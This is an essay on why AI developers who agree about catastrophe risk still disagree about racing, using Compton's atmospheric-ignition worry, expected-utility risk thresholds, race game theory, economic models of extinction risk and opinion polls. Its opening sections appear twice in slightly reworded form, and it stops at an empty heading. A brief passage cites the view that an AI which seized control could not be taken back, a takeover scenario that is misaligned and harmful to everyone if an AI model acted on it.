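# Why AI developers who agree on the risk still disagree about racing: risk tolerance and the value placed on winning

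## Why people who agree on the risk can disagree about taking it

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be first to build very capable AI systems, usually with less caution as a result. Many participants think such a system could cause human extinction or a disaster just as hard to reverse. A system's catastrophe probability is the chance that developing it ends that way. People may disagree about going ahead because they estimate this probability differently, but even those who agree on it may disagree because they want different things. For example, one person may accept a large risk for the sake of a longer life, while another would accept almost none, whatever the benefit.

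Leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, faced a choice of this kind in 1942. At a small meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse and burn up the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) places the visit that summer at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. In a 1956 memoir, Compton recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind (quoted in Polborn, 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*).

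Three years after the memoir, the novelist Pearl S. Buck published a conversation with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which he was much less strict. Inside Science quotes the passage in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Compton would not proceed if calculation put the chance of vaporising the earth above "approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that the figure came out slightly lower and the project continued.

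The support for this second judgement is thin. Polborn takes it from a 1986 history by Richard Rhodes, but Rhodes's wording is so close to Buck's that the book hardly counts as independent evidence. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. Wiescher and Langanke, summarising the memoir, report that the two men thought further experiments necessary, and mention no numerical limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe was not a neutral witness, though. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan (2023) reprints in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject and played down the concern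 that lingered in 1945. Accounts also differ on the number. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than Buck's figure. So although Compton recorded the first judgement himself, fourteen years later, the second is a story about him that may be true.

In Buck's story, which may not be true, Compton would accept a risk of up to three in a million, and the estimated risk was "slightly less". Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible, which rejects the estimate but doesn't challenge Compton's limit. Polborn also rejects the estimate, but because he thinks it was too low. He calls it "pure fantasy" to bound the chance so finely when the real doubt was whether the physicists had picked the right model, and he suggests one per cent as a more realistic figure. Anyone who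 accepted both Buck's limit and Polborn's figure would have had to stop, since the risk would have been more than three thousand times the limit.

### From preferences to a risk threshold

Compton's decision depended on four things, and a decision about advanced AI depends on the same four: the probability of catastrophe, how good things would be if the technology worked and the actor had it, the value of holding back, and how good or bad it would be if a rival (for Compton, Nazi Germany) succeeded instead. Only the probability of catastrophe is purely a belief. The other three are mostly matters of preference, though an actor needs some beliefs about the world to judge them.

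Economists usually combine such ingredients by calculating expected utility. The actor gives each outcome a number, called its utility, that reflects how much they want it. For each course of action, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the course with the highest total. Because utility measures how much someone wants an outcome, rather than the money or years of life it brings, a person who would get little from a second fortune gives it little utility, however large it is, and an impatient person gives less utility to benefits that arrive late.

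Leave the rival aside for now. Let extinction be worth 0, holding back 1 and success G. (The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the two fixed points on a thermometer.) If the catastrophe probability is p, going ahead has an expected utility of

(1 − p) × G + p × 0 = (1 − p)G

Holding back gives 1 for certain. So going ahead is the better choice when (1 − p)G is greater than 1, that is, when

p < 1 − 1/G

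The right-hand side is the actor's risk threshold, the catastrophe probability up to which they still prefer going ahead. Risk tolerance is how high that threshold is. The actor's own estimate of the danger appears nowhere in it. Here are three actors who all believe that the risk is 10 per cent:

| Actor | Value of success (G) | Expected utility of going ahead | Risk threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
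| A | 1.05 | 0.945 | 4.8 per cent | Hold back |
| B | 1.5 | 1.35 | 33 per cent | Go ahead |
| C | 35 | 31.5 | 97 per cent | Go ahead |

Only A refuses, because A thinks success would be 5 per cent better than holding back, which is too small a gain to justify a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. At this level of risk, going ahead is justified only if G is above about 1.11. The highest risk worth taking rises quickly with G and then levels off: it is 50 per cent at a G of 2, and raising G from 2 to 35 adds only another 47 points. At a risk of 10 per cent, then, the decision depends largely on whether success would be slightly or substantially better than holding back, and hardly at all on whether it would be ten or thirty times better.

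In these terms, Buck's limit of three in a million corresponds to a G of about 1.000003, meaning that having the bomb would have been better than not having it by three millionths of what extinction would destroy. The memoir's refusal to accept any chance corresponds to a threshold of zero, which is impossible if G is above 1. Someone who holds that position either sees no gain in success or will not accept any risk of extinction, however large the gain. In the second case, expected utility does not describe how they choose.

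Nobody can look up G. Saying that B's G is 1.5 only means that a one-in-three risk of extinction would leave B undecided, so the formula cannot show that B's threshold is wise. It can, however, show when someone's statements are inconsistent. For example, a person who sincerely counts success as twice as good as holding back, and who agrees that the risk is 10 per cent, would need to explain why they refuse to take it.

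### Mistaking tolerance for belief

In February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?*. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", which corresponds to a G of about 1.02. This threshold doesn't show how dangerous he thought AI was. One of the first commenters saw this and appropriately focused on the level of risk, arguing that Aaronson's position was inconsistent because the probability of doom could not reasonably be below about 0.3.

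Other readers took Aaronson's 0.02 for his estimate of the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he complained that he had never said this, and reported that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had asked why he believed the probability was "merely" 2 per cent. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and also put it at around 2 per cent. The two figures match by coincidence but measure different things, so new evidence about AI could change his estimate without changing his Faust parameter.

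Equal numbers would on their face leave Aaronson undecided, yet he favoured proceeding, "with extreme caution". The Faust parameter covers only the gain in knowledge, and Aaronson also thought the AI race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it. Even before AI, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2 per cent, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. If the world is in danger without advanced AI, holding back is not certain to deliver a value of 1. With H as the value of holding back, the threshold becomes 1 − H/G. If actor A comes to think that the world has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself without AI and that successful AI would remove this danger, H falls to 0.9 and A's threshold rises from 4.8 to 14 per cent. A now accepts the 10 per cent risk it previously rejected.

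The difference between tolerance and belief matters in practice, because two people who refuse for the same stated reason can respond differently to good news. In one hypothetical case, A and B, with their original values, both put the probability of catastrophe at 40 per cent, and both hold back. Safety researchers then find a way to reduce the risk to 10 per cent, and both accept the finding. B goes ahead, but A still refuses. Explaining both original refusals by fear of a 40 per cent risk would not account for this difference.

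### Informed actors and the race between them

The people whose choices matter most are the leaders of AI companies, who decide what to build and release; the investors who pay for it; the researchers who do the work; and the governments that can forbid it, fund it or compete themselves. They know about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* collects warnings from several company leaders and cites a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences. Of the respondents, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

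## Why people who agree on the risk can disagree about taking it

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to be first to build very capable AI systems, usually with less caution than they would otherwise take. Many of the people taking part think such a system could cause human extinction or a disaster just as hard to reverse. A system's catastrophe probability is the chance that developing it ends that way. People who estimate this probability differently will disagree about going ahead, but even people who give the same estimate may disagree because they want different things. One person may accept a large risk for the sake of a longer life, while another would accept almost no risk, whatever the benefit.

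Leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, faced such a choice in 1942. At a small meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse and burn up the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, place the visit in the summer of 1942 at Compton's holiday home on a Michigan lake. In a 1956 memoir, quoted by the economist Mattias Polborn (2025) in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Compton wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind.

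Three years after the memoir, the novelist Pearl S. Buck published a conversation with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which he was less strict. According to the passage, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not proceed if calculation put the chance of vaporising the earth above "approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that the figure came out slightly lower and the project continued.

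The support for this second judgement is thin. Polborn takes it from a 1986 history by Richard Rhodes, but Rhodes's wording is so close to Buck's that the book is hardly independent evidence. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. Wiescher and Langanke, summarising the memoir, report that the two men thought further experiments necessary, and mention no numerical limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. But the historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reprinted in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject and played down the concern that lingered in 1945. Accounts also differ on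 the number. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Compton published the first judgement himself, though fourteen years later, while the second is only attributed to him, perhaps correctly.

Buck's story, true or not, contains two numbers that happen to be close. The most risk Compton would accept was three in a million, and the estimated risk was "slightly less". Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was simply impossible, which rejects the estimate but doesn't change the limit. Polborn thinks the estimate was too low. He calls it "pure fantasy" to bound the chance so finely when the real doubt was whether the physicists had picked the right model, and he suggests one per cent as a more realistic figure. Anyone who held Buck's limit and believed that figure would have had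 to stop, because the risk would have been more than three thousand times the limit.

### From preferences to a risk threshold

Compton's decision depended on four things, and a decision about advanced AI depends on the same four. The first is the probability of catastrophe. The second is the value of success, meaning how good things would be if the technology worked and the actor had it. The third is the value of holding back. The fourth is how good or bad a rival's success would be, which matters because someone else may build the technology; Compton's rival was Nazi Germany. Only the probability of catastrophe is purely a belief. The other three are mostly matters of preference, though an actor needs some beliefs about the world to judge them.

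Economists usually combine probabilities and preferences by calculating expected utility. The actor assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much they want it. For each course of action, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the products, then choose the course with the highest total. Utility is different from money or years of life, because people can value the same gain differently. Someone who would get little from a second fortune gives it little utility, however large it is, and an impatient person gives less utility to benefits that arrive late.

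Leave the rival aside for now. Let extinction be worth 0, holding back 1 and success G. (The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the two fixed points on a thermometer.) If the catastrophe probability is p, going ahead has an expected utility of

(1 − p) × G + p × 0 = (1 − p)G

Holding back gives 1 for certain. So going ahead is the better choice when (1 − p)G is greater than 1, that is, when

p < 1 − 1/G

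The right-hand side is the actor's risk threshold, the catastrophe probability up to which they still prefer going ahead. Risk tolerance is how high that threshold is. The actor's own estimate of the danger appears nowhere in it. Here are three actors who all believe that the risk is 10 per cent:

| Actor | Value of success (G) | Expected utility of going ahead | Risk threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
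| A | 1.05 | 0.945 | 4.8 per cent | Hold back |
| B | 1.5 | 1.35 | 33 per cent | Go ahead |
| C | 35 | 31.5 | 97 per cent | Go ahead |

Only A refuses, because A thinks success would be 5 per cent better than holding back, which is too small a gain to justify a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. The dividing line at this risk is a G of about 1.11. Above it, the highest acceptable risk rises quickly and then levels off. A G of 2 already justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent, and raising G from 2 to 35 adds only another 47 percentage points. At a risk of 10 per cent, the decision therefore depends on whether success would be slightly or substantially better than the alternative, but not on whether it would be ten or thirty times better.

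In these terms, Buck's limit of three in a million corresponds to a G of about 1.000003, meaning that having the bomb would have been better than not having it by three millionths of what extinction would destroy. The memoir's position that no chance is acceptable corresponds to a threshold of zero, which no G above 1 can produce. Someone who holds that position either thinks success would bring no gain or won't accept any risk of extinction for a gain of any size, in which case expected utility doesn't describe how they choose.

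Nobody can look up G. Saying that B's G is 1.5 only means that a one-in-three risk of extinction would leave B undecided, so the formula can help check whether someone's statements are consistent, but not whether B's threshold is wise. For example, a person who sincerely counts success as twice as good as holding back, and who agrees that the risk is 10 per cent, would have to explain why if they refused to take it.

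### Mistaking tolerance for belief

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he published *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", which is a G of about 1.02. We can't tell from this limit how dangerous he thought AI was. One of the first readers to comment distinguished the risk Aaronson would accept from the risk AI posed, and objected that he was being inconsistent because his limit was 0.02 and the probability of doom could not reasonably be below about 0.3.

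Other readers took Aaronson's Faust parameter of 0.02 for his estimate of the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson complained that he had never said this, and reported that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had asked why he believed the probability was "merely" 2 per cent. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and also put it at around 2 per cent. The matching numbers make the two ideas easier to confuse, but new evidence about AI could change his estimate without changing his Faust parameter.

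Aaronson favoured proceeding, "with extreme caution", although equal numbers would seem to leave him undecided. The Faust parameter covers only the gain in knowledge, but he also thought the AI race about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, perhaps more likely. Even before AI, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2 per cent, from nuclear war, climate change and other causes. If the world is in danger even without advanced AI, holding back is not certain to deliver a value of 1. With the value of holding back written as H, the threshold becomes 1 − H/G. If actor A comes to think that the world has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself without AI, and that successful AI would remove this danger, H falls to 0.9 and A's threshold rises from 4.8 to 14 per cent. A now accepts the 10 per cent risk that looked unacceptable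 before.

Confusing risk tolerance with beliefs about risk also leads to bad predictions. Suppose A and B, with their original values, both put the probability of catastrophe at 40 per cent, and both hold back. Safety researchers then find a way to reduce the risk to 10 per cent, and both accept the finding. B goes ahead, but A still refuses. Someone who had attributed both refusals to the same fear could not explain why A and B now act differently.

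### Informed actors and the race between them

The people whose choices matter most are the company leaders who decide what AI to build and release, the investors who pay for it, the researchers who do the work, and the governments that can forbid it, fund it or compete themselves. They know about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes warnings from several company leaders and cites a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

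Informed actors also know where their rivals stand, so the Manhattan Project is a poor parallel in this respect. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Inside Science notes that Germany had mostly given up on building one by 1942, largely for logistical reasons. Better intelligence might have eased that race, but it would not help when all the competitors already know where the others stand.

What ties their decisions together is that the value of holding back depends on what the others do. Take two developers who both have A's values. Each also thinks that a rival's safe success would be worth 0.9, somewhat worse than if nobody built the system. Suppose that the catastrophe probability is 10 per cent whether one of them goes ahead or both do, and that if both do, each has an even chance of being first. Either developer then faces these expected utilities:

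| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | 0.81 |
| Go ahead | 0.945 | 0.88 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone, and there are two here. In one, both developers hold back and neither gains by starting. In the other, both go ahead and neither gains by stopping alone, although each would be better off if both stopped. In the second case, the size of the risk no longer affects the choice, because a developer who stops alone still faces the 10 per cent risk from its rival, so the choice depends only on whether it would rather win or lose. Polborn reaches a similar result in a formal model where the least careful developer sets the danger for everyone, so one who becomes more careful alone loses ground and makes nobody safer. That is a strong assumption, because if a second entrant makes both developers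 hastier, stopping alone reduces the risk somewhat.

The value of winning is how much better it is to be first than to survive with a rival first, relative to the loss from catastrophe. For A, it is (1.05 − 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.17. This differs from risk tolerance. If A hated the rival enough to value the rival's success at 0.2, A's value of winning would exceed 4, but with no rival A would still refuse any risk above 4.8 per cent.

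Two developers like A can stay out of a race if each trusts the other to do the same. If B replaces one of them, B will go ahead whatever A does, even though B agrees with A about the 10 per cent risk and how bad it would be to lose. B values success at 1.5, so even starting alone is worth 1.35 to B. A would have preferred that nobody start, but now does better by joining (0.88) than by staying out (0.81). Actors' positions in the race can also lead them to different choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states competing for superintelligence and finds that a frontrunner that fears catastrophe may rationally pause while the laggard still expects more from racing.

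## The case for accepting almost no risk of extinction

Actor A refused a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe because A thought success would be only 5 per cent better than holding back. Economists have a standard argument for a figure that low, even for a technology that might make everyone many times richer. They argue that extra wealth matters less and less to people who already have plenty, while extinction would take away everything they have. Other people refuse on moral grounds, because the risk would fall on people who never agreed to it and extinction would prevent later generations from existing.

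### What more wealth is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. In the simpler of his two models, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g (lower case, unlike the G for the value of success), and each year brings a chance δ that everyone dies. To keep the mathematics easy, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. After T years' worth of AI, humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT) every year for ever, where c₀ is consumption today. A planner acting for everyone chooses the T that gives the highest expected utility:

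e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ

N is the number of people, u(c) is the utility each gets from a year of consuming c, and ρ is the discount rate, at which the planner gives less weight to later years. N and ρ scale the gains and the losses equally, so they have no effect on the best T. The shape of u(c) does, and Jones uses a formula that is common in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

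The number γ (gamma) is risk aversion, which says how fast extra consumption loses value as people have more of it. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all, with death counting as 0. Jones chooses ū to fit the value that Americans appear to put on their own lives, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Since the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1, a year of life today then has a utility of 6 whatever γ is, but the value of getting richer varies a lot:

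| γ | u(c) | Today | Consumption doubled | Ten times as much | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 6 | 6.69 | 8.30 | No limit |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.50 | 6.90 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.38 | 6.495 | 6.5 |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling closes only half of the remaining gap to a utility ceiling of 7, so even a life with infinite consumption would be only a sixth better than an average American life today.

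Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is what people lose, on average, through the risk of extinction, and the right side is what they gain from growth. As people get richer, v(c) rises from its starting value of 6, because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less.

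If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, the planner should run it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. At a γ of 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. At a γ of 2, a year of life reaches that value once consumption has risen by 57 per cent, so the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. At a γ of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 per cent.

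If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of γ, because 2 times 6 is more than 10. Jones says he made up both annual risks for illustration. Still, they show that a high tolerance for risk can disappear when the assumed annual risk changes, since the planner who would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in the first case won't accept any in the second.

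The acceptable risk also falls as consumption rises. At a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, and would accept an annual risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth. The limit is 1.7 per cent for a person with average consumption and 0.8 per cent for a person with twice the average. Jones concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI. By the same reasoning, the wealthy people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious. If they go ahead anyway, they either are much less risk-averse than most people or want something besides consumption.

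### Why even infinite wealth justifies little risk

Jones's other model is closer to the choice in the previous section. The planner either introduces AI, and faces the whole extinction risk at that moment, or never introduces it. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The planner discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, after an allowance for births. Jones then finds the planner's risk threshold for several kinds of successful AI:

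| γ | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 per cent growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At a γ of 2, infinite consumption raises the threshold so little because utility has a ceiling. Ordinary growth would already make people richer, so holding back gives an average utility of 6.5 over the discounted future. Growth of 10 per cent raises that average to 6.83, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. Moving from 10 per cent growth to infinite consumption therefore raises G only from 1.05 to 1.08. Actor A's values are thus roughly those of an average American with a γ of 2 who expects AI to increase the growth rate fivefold.

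At a γ of 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually work with a γ above 1. But a γ above 1 doesn't necessarily make someone very cautious. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, at a γ of 1.5 the highest acceptable risk is about 10 per cent for an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent. On economic grounds alone, someone would need a γ of around 2 or more to reject any risk above a few per cent.

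### Longer lives and the distant future

Even a planner with a high γ accepts much more risk if AI would also make people live longer. When AI raises growth to 10 per cent and halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in Jones's model, the threshold at a γ of 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra years of life aren't subject to the limit on the value of extra consumption. As Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Halving mortality makes the future worth a third more to the planner even if nobody gets any richer, so G is one and a third and the threshold is 25 per cent.

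Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the threshold. Jones lowers the planner's discount rate from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent, again after allowing for births. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't affect mortality, the threshold at a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a much longer future that the planner cares about, and people in that future would have become rich without AI. As discounting disappears, this threshold falls to zero. If AI also halves mortality, however, the threshold rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because extra years of life in the distant future now count almost as much as those that come soon.

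The 91 per cent figure depends heavily on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean a population that grows faster for ever, and the planner adds up the utility of everyone in it. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born each year, AI doubles their lifespans and the planner doesn't discount. The threshold is then 50 per cent, which is still a huge risk. Concern for future people therefore doesn't automatically make someone cautious, but it does when they think those people will probably live well without AI.

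### A limit of less than one per cent

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much lower thresholds. They consider an AI that takes over the economy and either serves human interests or kills everyone immediately. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 per cent and successful AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. A planner acting for humanity would then accept the technology only if the extinction risk were no more than 0.28 per cent. That limit falls to about one in 87,000 if γ is 2 and rises to 45 per cent if γ is 1.

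These limits are lower than Jones's mainly because Growiec and Prettner put a far higher value on being alive. They assign no value to life at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, roughly 70 times the figure Jones takes from the value Americans put on their lives. Using Jones's figure in their main case raises the limit from 0.28 to about 16 per cent. Their model therefore supports near-zero tolerance much less strongly than their main result suggests.

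Their other results show that someone can accept a large risk and still care a great deal about reducing it. A planner with a γ of 1 would take a 10 per cent chance of extinction if the only alternative were to give up AI. But if money could remove the risk, the same planner would pay 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year for ever, to do so. (The people paying would be living in an economy that grew by 30 per cent a year.)

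Growiec and Prettner also doubt that one γ can represent all of humanity. Economists usually estimate it from how people manage their own money, which may not reveal how they feel about human extinction. A few leaders of AI companies may decide for everyone whether to take the risk, and Growiec and Prettner suspect from these leaders' business careers that they are less risk-averse than most people.

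### Future generations, consent and irreversibility

Jones's planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person is equally likely to die either way. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference and might want lower risk thresholds. The most familiar reason is that extinction prevents all future generations from existing.

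In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) shows how much counting future people can matter. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. If the loss includes the people who might one day live on Earth, 10¹⁶ by one conservative estimate, the average rises to 10 billion. Häggström doesn't rely on this calculation. With a large enough estimate of the future population, the same reasoning would rule out even crossing the street, because any action has some tiny chance of setting off a global disaster. He also thinks there is no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI may kill people who are alive today.

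Häggström's own argument starts with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save the passengers five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström concedes that a new AI model offers far more than five saved minutes, but it also endangers far more people. The driver also asks the passengers first, whereas AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believes they are risking.

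It is hard to say what asking for people's consent would involve. In medicine, each patient can refuse a treatment. If everyone had the same right over new technology, one person could stop any project that affected the whole world, and Häggström accepts that technological progress would end. He therefore asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. An informed electorate might vote to take a substantial risk, which weakens the objection from consent as an argument for near-zero risk. The objection is about who may choose the acceptable level of risk. A company leader with actor B's values could be right that a 10 per cent risk is worth taking by those values, and still have no right to impose it on people with actor A's values.

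Häggström considers zero risk impossible and doesn't demand it. He declines to name his own limit, saying only that it is far below the present danger, which he puts well above 10 per cent. He warns against applying a limit to one AI model at a time. If companies accepted Aaronson's 2 per cent for each new release, and each release carried that much risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Anyone who names a threshold therefore needs to say whether it covers one system or AI development as a whole.

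Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a decision to wait can usually be reversed. Growiec and Prettner argue that humans could not take back control from an AI that had seized it, so developers would have to get its goals right at the first attempt. This gives even risk-tolerant people a reason to delay. Actor B, who values success at 1.5, would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent if the alternative were never to build the system. But if B can either go ahead at a risk of 10 per cent or wait until research has cut the risk to 1 per cent, going ahead has an expected utility of 1.35 and waiting has one of 1.485, minus whatever the delay loses. B should therefore wait unless the delay would destroy more than about 9 per cent of the benefit. This reasoning is weaker when B has a rival, because B gains little safety by waiting if someone else goes ahead in the meantime.

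### What the public would accept

Most Americans seem to want strict conditions on advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults in which 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI delayed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or never built. Only 5 per cent wanted developers to build it as quickly as possible.

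Neither question measured how small a risk respondents would count as safe. A person who wants proof of safety might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster or insist on one in a million. The answers also don't amount to a rejection of AI. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, they preferred the standards by 66 to 21 per cent.

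Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives the full results of the 2025 survey, comes closer to measuring a trade-off. Of the respondents, 66 per cent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 58 per cent called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it. The two figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least about 24 per cent of respondents must have said both. The survey didn't ask those people what chance of extinction they would accept for an end to ageing, so their threshold is unknown.

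Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group Bryson Gillette lists. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have endorsed both, which makes such answers a poor guide to the risk anyone would actually accept.

Worry also doesn't show how much risk people will tolerate. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent of whom thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the worried voters may accept the danger, but others may think their vote won't affect it.

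### The lives lost by waiting

Refusing to build AI could also lead to more deaths, if AI would have cured diseases. With the 1 per cent death rate in Jones's model, 80 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, and an AI that halved the rate would save 40 million people in its first year. One percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. On this count, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The comparison is crude because it counts every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, so counting lost years of life instead would make delay easier to justify, unless AI could give old people as many extra years as young ones.

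The deaths are therefore a strong argument against delays that achieve nothing, but a weaker one against delays that make AI safer. Jones says that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and to apply calculations like his once the risk can't fall any further. The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls. A blog post that extends his simpler model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, considers a six-month pause that cuts the annual extinction risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause was worthwhile only if γ was fairly low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by a tenth. In the other cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighed the gain in safety. A planner with a high γ gains little from the pause because they would run the AI only briefly anyway, so the result doesn't mean that cautious people should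 rush.

AI might also save lives by preventing other catastrophes, which is one of Aaronson's reasons for accepting a 2 per cent risk. Growiec and Prettner reply that these other dangers are much smaller. They expect that humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred. Even the most pessimistic of these estimates is thousands of years, which implies an annual risk of a few hundredths of a per cent. If they are right, humanity could spend decades making AI safer before the other risks add up to even 2 per cent. Advanced AI might also make the other dangers worse, for example by designing new pathogens. Aaronson thinks the other risks are far higher than Growiec and Prettner do, so their disagreement is partly about the facts.

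People who are old or ill don't have decades to wait, however. An 80-year-old who hopes AI will cure ageing may lose the whole benefit if the cure comes 20 years later, even if the delay makes everyone younger much safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued, based on the life expectancy of people alive today, that a high risk can be worth taking.

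## The case for accepting high risk to gain longer lives sooner

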